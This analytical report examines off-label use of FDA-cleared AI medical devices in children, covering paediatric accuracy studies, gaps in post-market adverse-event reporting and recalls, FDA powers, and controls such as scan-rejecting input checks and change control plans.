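Using a device on a child is therefore plainly off-label for about a quarter of the devices on the list. For most of the rest, the wording neither includes nor excludes children, so a doctor can arguably stay within the indications while using software that nobody has tried on a child. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health*, a review, advises doctors to check the indications and the 510(k) summary before using any AI system on children. This is sensible, but for most devices the indications statement will not settle whether use on children is covered.

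Only five distinct products were exclusively for children, and the first was authorised in 2020. Ten of the 18 clinical areas on the list, including eye care and dentistry, had no device with specific paediatric ages. Only seven companies had extended a product for adults or unspecified ages to cover children.

An earlier study, *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024), found a much higher share of devices labelled for children, 149 of 876 (17 percent). The two studies mostly agree once the same kinds of label are counted. Brewster and colleagues counted any explicit mention of children, while Zapotoczny and colleagues separated specific ages from general phrases such as "all ages". Adding Zapotoczny and colleagues' 102 general labels to their 42 specific ones gives 15 percent.

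Brewster and colleagues also checked whether the 149 devices labelled for children had been tested on children. Only 28 (19 percent) had public documents that described children in the data used to validate the software. Another 22 had documents showing tests on adults only. For the remaining 99, the documents did not make clear whether the data included children.

The FDA's device centre counts patients as paediatric until they turn 22, so a device can be considered paediatric even if it is only for adults. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices whose indications included patients under 22, but 74 of those were indicated only for patients aged 18 or older.

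### How adult software performs on children

A thyroid algorithm developed for adults is often cited as a warning about use in young patients. Policywise's *Beyond the label* (2026), a blog post by three specialists who help lead an FDA-supported consortium for children's devices, reports that the algorithm's specificity was just 36 percent in these patients. The original paper's results are more mixed.

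*Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound in Children and Young Adults* (2022) tested the algorithm on 139 patients aged 21 or under, half of them older than 17. Each had a thyroid lump that doctors had already biopsied or removed, so the researchers knew which lumps were cancer. The published percentages imply 56 cancers and 83 benign lumps. The algorithm missed 7 of the cancers and rated 53 of the benign lumps as suspicious. Three radiologists judging by overall impression missed about 23 of the cancers on average and suspected about 17 of the benign lumps. Relying on the algorithm would have meant far fewer missed cancers but many more unnecessary needle biopsies.

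The algorithm's specificity was about 16 percentage points lower in younger patients than in adults. *Management of Thyroid Nodules Seen on US Images* (2019) reported that in adults it caught 13 of 15 cancers and correctly identified 44 of 84 benign lumps, a specificity of 52 percent. Radiologists using a standard points system for thyroid lumps had a specificity of about 51 percent in both groups. Both samples were small and the confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the algorithm's true loss could be much smaller or larger. The algorithm was a research tool, not a cleared product, so these results are better evidence of the general risk of moving from adults to children than of how any device on the FDA's list performs.

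Tests of a commercial chest X-ray product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, at two hospitals are closer to everyday use. The software marks suspected abnormalities on the image and gives each a score out of 100. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran it on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 or under at a South Korean hospital. At the time, its maker intended it for patients aged 19 and over.

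A paediatric radiologist found abnormalities on 347 of the X-rays, and the software detected 233 of these (67 percent). Its results varied widely with the abnormality and the child's age. It detected 66 of 67 collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), but only 64 percent of the dense patches that often indicate pneumonia. Leaving aside errors about heart size, 81.5 percent of the X-rays it got wrong came from children aged two or under. When Shin and colleagues excluded those children and the heart-size findings, sensitivity rose to 86 percent. The radiologist had seen the software's output before deciding, which may have made the software look better than it was.

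Three years later, *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer version on 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Germany. The software caught 175 of the 200 abnormal X-rays and wrongly flagged 134 of the 758 normal ones. It correctly identified 74 percent of normal X-rays as normal in children aged 2 to 6, compared with 90 percent in those aged 7 to 14.

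Agarwal and colleagues then raised the score at which the software reports an abnormality from 15, the maker's threshold for adults, to 44.5, which they calculated suited these children better. This cut false alarms from 134 to about 58, but it also cut the number of abnormal X-rays the software caught from 175 to 160. The researchers chose the threshold using the same children they tested it on, so it would probably perform worse elsewhere. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the hospital. The 15 additional missed X-rays may outweigh the reduction in false alarms, particularly if the doctor relying on the software is inexperienced.

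By the time of the German study, European certification covered patients aged 14 and over, including 16-year-olds, who would have been outside the intended age range in the Korean study.

Results can be far worse. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* reports that one system detected only 19 percent of tuberculosis cases in children.

### Why accuracy changes

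Many of the errors arise from children's anatomy. The thymus, a gland in the upper chest, is large in infants and shrinks with age. The chest software marked the normal thymus of a four-month-old girl as a nodule and a dense patch of lung, with a score of 88. A baby's heart also takes up more of the chest than an adult's. Doctors consider a heart normal if it spans up to 60 percent of the chest's width in a newborn, or up to 50 percent in an adult. In the Korean study, the software correctly identified 18 enlarged hearts and wrongly reported about 135 others as enlarged.

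Even if software is equally accurate in adults and children, its positive results are less reliable in children when fewer of them have the disease. Suppose a program for diabetic eye disease detects 87 percent of cases and correctly identifies 91 percent of healthy patients as healthy. In a group of 1,000 adults, 200 of whom have the disease, it flags 174 of them and 72 healthy people, so most of the flags are correct. In 1,000 children, 40 of whom have the disease, it flags 35 of them and 86 healthy children, so most of the flags are wrong. A doctor used to adult patients would place too much confidence in a positive result in a child.

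Disease frequency also affects where the maker sets the threshold, because the maker has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each case found. That helps explain why the best threshold for the German children was so far from the adult one.

Radiographers also X-ray children with different equipment and techniques. They use less radiation, which can make images grainier, and often X-ray small children lying down. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the software sometimes misidentified blood vessels visible in the lungs as fluid when children were lying down. The study compared age groups but not machines, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from equipment.

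Developers have few images of children on which to train software. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) describes a study, published in *Nature Health* in April 2026, which found that public collections of medical images contain too few children. Zapotoczny and colleagues point out that doctors try to limit X-rays in children because of the radiation, which also limits the supply of training images.

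### When off-label use helps

The best evidence in favour of off-label use comes from the diabetic eye software that the FDA authorised in 2018 as IDx-DR. Young people with diabetes need regular eye exams, but many never see a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21. The FDA had not cleared the software for this age group. Half the patients had their eyes photographed and assessed by the software during a diabetes appointment. The other half received a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why the exam mattered.

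All 81 patients in the software group completed the exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22 percent) in the referral group. The software reported disease in 25 patients. A retina specialist reviewed the photographs and estimated the software's sensitivity at 100 percent and its specificity at 78.9 percent, which implies that about 10 of the 25 had the disease and 15 did not. None of the 18 patients examined in the referral group had it. If the groups were alike, several of the 64 who did not go probably had undetected eye disease.

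Wolf and colleagues measured completed exams, not eyesight, and the researchers' listed affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which sells the software. In their second result, 16 of the 25 patients in whom the software reported disease (64 percent) then saw a specialist, compared with 22 percent of the whole referral group, but those 25 had just been told they had eye disease and the referral group had not.

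The software also had a lower specificity in young patients, at 79.3 percent in *The SEE Study*, which tested it on 310 patients aged 5 to 21, compared with 91 percent in its main trial in adults. The software caught six of the seven cases in the study, a sensitivity of 85.7 percent with a confidence interval of 42.1 to 99.6 percent. Seven cases are too few to establish how often it misses the disease in children.

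Even so, using it in that clinic looks reasonable. A false alarm leads to a visit to an eye specialist, which guidelines recommend for many of these children anyway. Most of them would probably not have had an exam otherwise.

### Should doctors use adult AI on children?

Supporters of off-label use in children can point to the shortage of alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the FDA had not specifically authorised any computer-aided detection product for children. Such a product could take many years to arrive, because the market is small, studies in children are harder to run, and makers may expect little profit. Doctors have long faced the same shortage with drugs and have used adult products with care. AI developed for adults can also clearly benefit children. AuntMinnieEurope reports that AI methods for reconstructing CT images have cut children's radiation dose by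 one-third to two-thirds while keeping the images good enough for diagnosis.

Supporters of off-label use also argue that a doctor can combine the software's output with everything else known about the patient. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, some respondents worried that restricting AI to its designed purpose would stifle innovation. One compared off-label AI to prescribing diabetes medicines for weight loss. Others thought any departure from that purpose was too risky. Those who favoured flexibility still tended to want safeguards, such as ethical approval.

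The comparison with off-label drugs is limited because doctors can often see how a patient responds to a drug and change the dose. When software misses pneumonia on an X-ray, the doctor sees an unmarked image, just as if the lungs were healthy. Accuracy in adults is also a poor guide to which findings the software will miss in children. A doctor who knew only the chest program's adult results could not have predicted that, in children, it would find nearly every collapsed lung but miss a third of the dense patches.

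Much depends on who checks the result. A paediatric radiologist will recognise a normal thymus and ignore the software's mark, but needs the software least. An emergency doctor working alone at night has the most to gain from help reading a baby's X-ray, but is the least likely to notice when the software is wrong. Clinical judgement is therefore least dependable as a safeguard in the hospitals where doctors are most tempted to use adult software on children.

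Using adult software only as a second look, after a qualified person has read the image, avoids most of this danger but does little for hospitals without a qualified reader. Using it as the only look is much harder to justify unless, as in the diabetic eye clinic, most errors do little harm and the patient would otherwise go unexamined. Neither condition holds for infants' chest X-rays. The doctor who makes the choice may also be held legally responsible for it.

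Off-label use could also prolong the shortage. If hospitals buy adult software and use it on children anyway, makers have less reason to pay for a paediatric study. One remedy is to require every maker to state whether its device is for children and whether it tested the device on them. The Policywise post supports such a rule but raises the concern that companies would simply print "not indicated for pediatric use" on the label. It also calls for the FDA to accept smaller studies and data from routine care, and for financial incentives like those for rare-disease drugs. Its writers are specialists whose consortium supports companies that develop children's devices, so they have an interest in such funding, but their concern about labels is realistic. In Zapotoczny and colleagues' data, the median FDA review took 162 days for devices with specific paediatric ages and 134 days for the others,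 although the difference was only just statistically significant.

An explicit exclusion of children would still help doctors. A doctor who finds no age in the indications may assume that children are included. The words "not tested in children" would at least prompt the doctor to ask who will check the result.

### How common is off-label use?

No published study appears to have measured how often American clinicians use cleared AI devices off-label. In its stroke letter, the FDA said that some doctors may have misunderstood the software, but did not say how many. The accuracy studies in children tested adult software on stored X-rays and do not show whether hospitals use it on children in practice.

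Surveys of AI use do not establish how cleared devices are used outside their indications. Gottschlich, Kist and colleagues (2026) drew on a national survey that asked paediatricians whether they had used AI tools at work in the previous year. A paediatrician who had used only a note-taking assistant, which usually needs no clearance, could answer yes. OC Academy describes an international survey in which many leading children's hospitals had adopted at least one AI tool, most often for estimating children's bone age. A children's hospital would expect to find software meant for children for that task, so high adoption there is weak evidence of off-label use.

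Hospitals could measure some use outside the indications from records they already keep. Digital scans normally include the patient's age and the scanner model, and the software or the hospital's network usually logs which scans the software processed. Comparing these records with the indications would show how often the software is used on patients outside the cleared age range or on scans from the wrong equipment. The age comparison would not be possible for the 565 entries that do not mention age.

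The software logs would also not reveal the problem described in the stroke letter, because a radiologist who reads every scan in full and a neurologist who is reassured when no alert arrives leave the same record. Researchers would have to compare when doctors received alerts, when they read the reports and when they acted, or ask them what they think a missing alert means.

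## Would reporting after sale reveal use outside the cleared scope?

Reports filed after sale would reveal only a small part of the use outside the cleared scope. The FDA learns about problems with devices on the market mainly from reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. When a doctor uses a program for a purpose the FDA did not clear, the program usually hasn't malfunctioned. If a patient is harmed, the hospital may attribute it to the doctor's mistake and overlook the software.

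### Following one missed clot

Suppose a patient with a weak arm arrives at a small hospital that uses stroke triage software. The software sends no alert, the neurologist takes this to mean there is no large blockage, and nobody calls the larger hospital that could remove one. An hour later the radiologist reads the angiogram and finds a clot in an M2 branch. The patient reaches the larger hospital too late to regain full use of the arm.

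Staff will notice the delay but may not notice the software's part in it. Reviewers would probably ask why the neurologist did not phone the radiologist, which is reasonable because the FDA cleared the software only to put urgent scans first. But that question directs attention to the neurologist, and a missing alert leaves no evidence except perhaps a line in a log. The FDA made a similar point when it refused the Harrison.ai petition. Carey reports that the agency rejected the claim that radiologists readily detect changes in how well such software works, because doctors may not learn a patient's true condition until after a misdiagnosis.

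The hospital then has to decide whether it must report. If a device may have contributed to a death, the FDA's Medical Device Reporting rule requires the hospital to tell the FDA and the maker within ten working days. If it may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must tell the maker within the same period. Doctors' offices are exempt, so a family practice that uses retinal software doesn't have to report. Individual clinicians and patients can report voluntarily.

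Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the rule counts user error and inadequate labelling among the possible factors in a reportable event. The neurologist's mistake therefore does not excuse the hospital from reporting. But a hospital that blames the neurologist may never ask whether the software contributed.

If the hospital does tell the maker, the maker generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Suppose the maker checks the scan and finds that the program was not designed to search the M2 branches. The program did not malfunction, and the maker need not report the injury if a medically qualified person could reasonably conclude that the program did not contribute to it.

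If the maker files a report, it goes into MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse event reports. The form identifies a product by details such as its model, lot and serial number, which suit an infusion pump better than a program that the maker updates over the internet. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, cites a finding that 44.9 percent of radiology AI devices had received software updates. Unless the reporter gives the version, the FDA may not know which one missed the clot. The form also has no question about what the hospital was using the program for. The FDA has a problem code for off-label use, but the reporter has to know the program's indications and choose to apply the code.

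The FDA also cannot tell from MAUDE how often doctors use a device. Suppose the agency receives ten reports of missed clots for one product and two for another. If hospitals ran the first on a million scans and the second on ten thousand, the second would look safer in the database but have 20 times as many reports per scan.

The FDA can learn more by inspecting a company's complaint files. It found the lost transmissions from iRhythm's heart monitor this way, about three years after the first known complaints. But these files contain only what customers chose to complain about.

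The reporting system works better when a device gives a written result that later proves wrong. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, which assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a new scan showed that the first result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst, not the software, and the event was recorded in MAUDE as an injury. Babic and colleagues consider that classification inaccurate because the device did not cause the injury. But the rule covers user error, so HeartFlow seems to have complied.

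### Published analyses of MAUDE reports

Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 with a set of 823 cleared AI devices. Of the reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. Both deaths involved users of the same blood glucose meter, and nothing in either report suggested that the meter was responsible.

A laboratory machine that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of the reports and the glucose meter for 275, together 63 percent. In the table published by Babic and colleagues, the four product codes with the most reports have 776, or 82 percent, which does not match their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent.

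The same table has only two reports, one malfunction and one injury, under the main product code for radiology triage software. This is the most common type of software that helps doctors interpret images, and by the end of 2023 the FDA had already warned doctors about misuse of the stroke versions. None of the 266 reports that researchers found on machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021 involved a stroke triage product. The "real-world use" information behind the FDA's warning probably came from another source.

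Many reports also lack the details that would show whether a use was within the cleared scope.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73 percent may be too high, because the counts Babic and colleagues give for that field add up to 610 of 943, or 65 percent. Even 65 percent is well above the figure for other devices.

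A few reports do describe use outside a device's scope. Five of the 266 came from people who used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got a reading of normal rhythm. The monitor detects irregular heartbeats and cannot detect a heart attack. One user put off seeking care because of the reading. The maker attributed all five events to user error and pointed to its labelling. These people made much the same mistake as a neurologist who relies on the absence of an alert, but they could easily connect the reading to the heart attack because they saw the result on a screen and had the heart attack the same day.

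Only 18 of the 266 reports concerned problems with how people used a device, while the other 248 concerned faults in the device. Ten of the 18 described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248. This does not mean that misuse is usually harmful, because people seldom report misuse that had no consequences, whereas makers must report many harmless malfunctions.

In many reports it is unclear whether the AI was involved. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 (25.2 percent), and another 148 (34.5 percent) contained too little information to tell. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices on the FDA's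 AI list. At least 115 of these mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

Reuters also examined TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. At least 10 of the later reports described injuries, and two patients who had strokes are suing. The number of operations may also have risen, but MAUDE does not record how many are performed. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

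At least 16 reports describe alleged failures by Medtronic's implanted heart monitors to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event, but it would not explain each case in full. Anyone looking for use outside the cleared scope would need to examine confusion about what a device does, but a reader of MAUDE has only the maker's summary.

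Lin and colleagues found 489 reported adverse events, but these concerned only 36 of the 691 devices they studied. The other 655 may be safe or little used, or their errors may have gone unnoticed.

Some errors would be missed even if everyone reported diligently. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The program is badly wrong, but no single result proves it, because a patient with an 80 percent chance of disease may still be healthy. The same applies to the chest X-ray software that wrongly flagged about a quarter of normal X-rays in children aged 2 to 6. A doctor who sees one false alarm has no reason to think the program is malfunctioning. The problem appears only when someone compares many results with the correct diagnoses, separately for each age group.

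### Recalls and outcome studies

Researchers have also used recalls to judge AI devices after sale. A recall can be a correction, such as a software patch, or a removal from the market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 devices (6.3 percent) had 182 recall events in total. They counted each combination of a device and a recall number as one event.

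Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4 percent) happened within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for 510(k) devices generally. The 43 percent is a share of recalls, and only about 3.4 percent of the devices had a recall in their first year, some of them several. Reuters wrote that the 43 percent was about twice the "recall rate" of similar devices, but the comparison is of how early recalls happen, not how many devices companies recall.

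Recalls were more likely for devices whose public summaries reported no clinical testing (odds ratio 2.8) and for those made by publicly traded companies (odds ratio 5.9). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch devices too soon. Large companies may also have more customers to find faults and more staff to process recalls. The study did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

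The study does not measure off-label use. Lee and colleagues sorted recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave, and the largest group was diagnostic or measurement errors, with 109 events. An error in a child scanned with software cleared for adults would be counted the same way as an error in an adult. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a manufacturer could have fixed a problem without appearing in the count.

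Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, came closer to identifying use outside the cleared scope. They combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled, and sorted the problems into 27 international categories. One category covers failure to use a device as its maker expected. Of the 31 devices with a problem in that category, 12 (39 percent) had been recalled, compared with 31 (3.6 percent) of the other 872.

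Ren and colleagues' data cannot support their conclusion that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. They recorded whether anyone had ever reported such a problem, not whether the report came before the recall, and a recall notice may prompt users to file reports. After adjustment for other factors, the estimated risk of recall was 3.3 times as high for devices with such reports, with a range of 0.97 to 10.7, so the true difference could be negligible. The category also mixes off-label use with ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a calibration.

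Studies of patient outcomes can detect harm even if nobody suspects the device, but Lunde and colleagues found such studies for only three of 1,357 AI devices. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had any registered trial. Neither this work nor the recall study measures off-label use. More trials of the same kind would not measure it either, because trials normally enrol the patients a maker hopes to treat, and the existing ones almost always excluded children. Even an excellent trial of adult chest software could reveal nothing about the infants on whom hospitals also use it.

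### What the FDA can order

Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order the maker of a class II or III device to study it after sale, generally for up to three years, without waiting for reports. It can do so if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, which should cover software that could miss a stroke, or if it expects significant use in children, whether or not the label mentions them. The FDA could therefore order a study of a chest X-ray program cleared for adults because hospitals use it on children.

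The FDA can also require monitoring through the special controls for a whole type of device, which bind every maker of that type. The existing controls for triage software cover testing before sale and labelling, but the FDA could add monitoring to them.

The FDA can also order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, but it rarely needs to because companies nearly always recall products voluntarily. If a program works well for its cleared purpose but is used off-label, a clearer label or a letter to doctors, like the one on stroke software, would be a better response than a recall.

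No one appears to have published a count of how often the FDA has used section 522 or monitoring controls on AI devices. The agency's known actions on uses beyond the clearance are mostly warning letters to makers, along with the stroke letter.

The agency may also lack the staff to do more. According to Reuters, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA unit that assesses imaging software were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025, and a unit that writes policy on digital devices lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department says it is still recruiting and applies the same standards as before.

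### Does the FDA need new powers?

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Its questions covered data sources, monitoring tools, how people work with the software, and what should trigger a reassessment (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). It took comments until 1 December 2025 and stressed that it was not announcing new expectations. The FDA does not appear to have issued guidance based on the replies, though in August 2026 it published a separate discussion paper that includes options for monitoring generative devices (FDA, 2026).

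In the FDA's 2026 appropriations, passed in November 2025, Congress gave the agency 90 days to assess its existing authority and report any changes in the law it needs to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices in use. The report was due in February 2026, but the FDA does not appear to have published it. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement in June 2026 without mentioning a finished report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended a similar assessment in 2024.

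In the meantime, the FDA has asked Congress for other powers, including more authority over imported devices and over the reliability of companies' data, in its *Summary of FY 2026 Legislative Proposals*. Its April 2026 proposals again covered device imports, according to Mintz (2026). Neither power would give the FDA information on how hospitals use AI. In Congress, the committee report on the 2027 appropriations calls for faster access to new products and stronger accountability after sale, according to Maynard Nexsen's *FY2027 Appropriations Committee Report (H.R. 8646)*.

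Harrison.ai proposed replacing some reviews before sale with monitoring afterward. Its petition, filed on 22 October 2025, covered triage, detection and diagnostic software in radiology. A company that already held a clearance for such software could have launched new products without another 510(k) if it met conditions that included monitoring after sale. The ordinary 510(k) route would have stayed open, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Harrison.ai argued that the United States faces a shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that review was slowing the adoption of useful software.

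The FDA published the petition in December 2025 and received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover new products as well as small changes to existing ones. The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limitations of monitoring after sale among the FDA's reasons. Carey adds that each maker would have judged the risk of its own product and designed a monitoring plan to match, and that the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans. The agency suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead.

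People who think the FDA's existing powers are enough can point to section 522 and special controls, whose limits the agency has hardly tested on AI. The FDA can also loosen oversight by exempting a class II device type from review if the evidence supports it. The denial shows only that this petition failed to persuade the agency.

Those who want new powers argue that the reporting system was built for hardware that breaks. Babic and colleagues propose that makers report every three months on important changes in where and on whom hospitals use a device, even if nobody has been hurt. Of the published proposals, this would come closest to revealing use outside the cleared scope. A maker would have little reason to hide its customers' off-label use, because the FDA cannot find a new intended use from the maker's knowledge of that use alone. But a maker whose program runs entirely inside a hospital's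 network may not know how the hospital uses it.

The FDA's existing powers look sufficient for investigating a specific concern. For example, it could order the makers of stroke software to study what doctors do when no alert arrives. Routine monitoring of every authorised AI device would be harder, because orders under section 522 apply to makers, but hospitals hold most of the records of who used a program, on which patients and for what. Hospital registries could pool those records, but the law requires hospitals to report only deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA has no obvious way to make them share the rest.

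## What can keep a device within the scope it was tested for?

Reports filed after sale provide little information, so controls that keep a device within its tested scope are important. A device can go beyond that scope through the maker's claims, the clinician's use or changes to the software, and most controls address only one of these. There is little evidence that the controls work. The most useful experiments come from radiotherapy, where researchers planted errors and counted how many the staff caught.

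### Labels and training

The cheapest way to prevent off-label use is to write the device's limits on the label and repeat them in training. This works only if clinicians read the label and remember the limits when they use the device.

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, studied a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, which designs radiation treatments automatically after a staff member enters the dose and the width of the margin around the tumour. The researchers generated plans for 20 prostate cancer patients and deliberately entered a wrong dose or margin in five of them. Five medical physicists then reviewed all 20 plans. The researchers assumed that users often don't read the user guide, so they did not give it to the physicists.

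Four of the five physicists caught the wrong dose in the first half of the test and three did in the second. The researchers put the overall rate at 80 percent, though those counts suggest about 70. Two physicists never checked the margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but also objected to plans with correct margins, at rates that work out to 14, 11 and 6 of the 16. In half the plans, the target's on-screen name served as a label by stating whether the margin was standard, but this made no difference.

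The study was small, took place at one cancer centre and tested data entry, not off-label use. But a physicist who overlooks a note about the margin is much like a doctor who overlooks an age limit. After a group discussion, the researchers ranked default settings and on-screen alerts as likely to be the most effective remedies, with training near the bottom and warnings in the user guide last. Training reaches only the people who attend, and they forget the details.

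### Software that refuses the wrong scan

Software can also check whether a scan falls within its cleared scope before analysing it. It can read the patient's age and the scanner model stored with the image, and often the body part and scanning protocol, and reject a scan that doesn't fit. This works even if nobody in the hospital has read the device's label.

In the study that tested chest X-ray software on Korean children, a check that refused children aged two or under would have prevented most of the software's errors other than those about heart size. A check that enforced the maker's adult age limit would have refused every X-ray in the study.

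*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment, which relied on people to check scans for an earlier version of the radiotherapy software. Before the software accepts a CT scan, a radiation therapist must answer six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the scan shows the right patient and covers enough of the body. A single "no" blocks the scan. Five therapists watched a training video and reviewed 15 scans containing three kinds of planted error. Four caught every error. The fifth pointed out the errors aloud but was distracted and approved every scan anyway. An automatic check of the age field would not depend on anyone's attention.

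Automatic checks can enforce only limits that someone has written down, and the indications of most AI devices do not mention age. The checks also accept wrong values that are plausible. The radiotherapy software already restricted each entry to a permitted range, but it accepted a radiation dose of 66 gray when the correct dose was 60.

When a program rejects a scan, it also has to make that obvious, or a doctor waiting for an alert could mistake the lack of one for a negative result. The program should display "not analysed" on the screen where the alert would have appeared.

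A strict check would also block off-label use that helps patients, such as the eye screening of young people with diabetes in Wolf and colleagues' trial. A warning that doctors can override by giving a reason would be better in such cases. The hospital would then have a record of off-label use, which few hospitals seem to have now. But doctors will click through warnings that appear too often.

### Leaving unflagged scans in the queue

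For triage software, the main safeguard is the radiologist's worklist. A flag should change only the order of the scans, and each scan should stay on the list until a radiologist has read it, so that a missing flag can delay a diagnosis but not prevent it.

McNamara and colleagues cite studies in which triage software shortened the wait for flagged scans. Those studies support the software's cleared purpose but do not show how carefully radiologists read unflagged scans. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computerised diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6 percent of cases. Knowing that the software found nothing could sway a radiologist in the same way.

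Adding another person to the process does not always help. In Nealon and colleagues' study, physicists gave final approval to the outlines of organs and tumours. The researchers deleted ten slices from one outline, and the software's report warned of large edits. After a software bug forced the researchers to restart this part of the test, none of the physicists noticed the missing slices. The researchers stopped counting the physicists' approval as a check on the outlines and assigned that check to the radiation oncologists.

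Changing the display worked better. Four trainee doctors compared prescriptions with the software's order form and caught 75 percent of the planted errors. They said the form was so condensed that mistakes were easy to overlook. After the researchers rearranged it, five new trainees caught every error. Both groups were small, but the result suggests a remedy for the missing stroke alert. The stroke team's phone app could show "not yet read" beside every scan until the radiologist's report arrives, so that the team doesn't mistake the absence of an alert for a negative result.

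### Planned changes and letters to file

Input checks and worklists don't limit a maker's changes to its software. A maker can update a cleared device without a new submission in two ways.

| | Letter to file | Predetermined change control plan (PCCP) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Those the maker considers too minor for a new 510(k) | Significant changes that the maker listed in advance |
| Who agrees to them | The maker alone | The FDA, when it authorises the device |
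| How the maker tests them | By methods it chooses | By methods and pass marks fixed in the plan |
| What the public can see | Usually nothing | A summary of the plan |

Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of the risks, including the combined effect of all the changes.

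The FDA gave several hypothetical examples in the December 2024 text of this guidance. In one, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and to support new X-ray machines. The retrained model reaches the target and performs as well on the new machines as on the old ones, so the maker can release the update without asking the FDA again.

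The maker then uses the same images to train the model to find collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the plan does not include it, so the maker needs a new submission. The radiologist would still get only a flag in the queue, but for a different condition.

A maker also has to carry out a listed change as its plan describes. In another example, a maker retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it would need a new submission too. If a change fails its test, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. It must also compare each new version with both the original and the previous one, so that small losses of accuracy don't add up over successive updates. A device that departs from its plan is generally adulterated and misbranded, the same violations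 that the FDA alleges over uncleared claims.

The plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a submission, so they do not replace letters to file. A maker that wrongly judges a change to be minor, as the FDA believes Nihon Kohden did, would never consult its plan. The plans also cover only changes the maker foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of European proposals to adopt the same mechanism, points out that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate the changes they will need.

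According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent) had a plan for later changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how one such plan was used for Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The maker had to show that its updated model met the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. It tested the model on patients who were not in the training data, and checked that the model was no worse for particular groups of patients. This suggests that a plan can work as intended, but one example cannot show whether plans reduce the number of changes that the FDA never sees.

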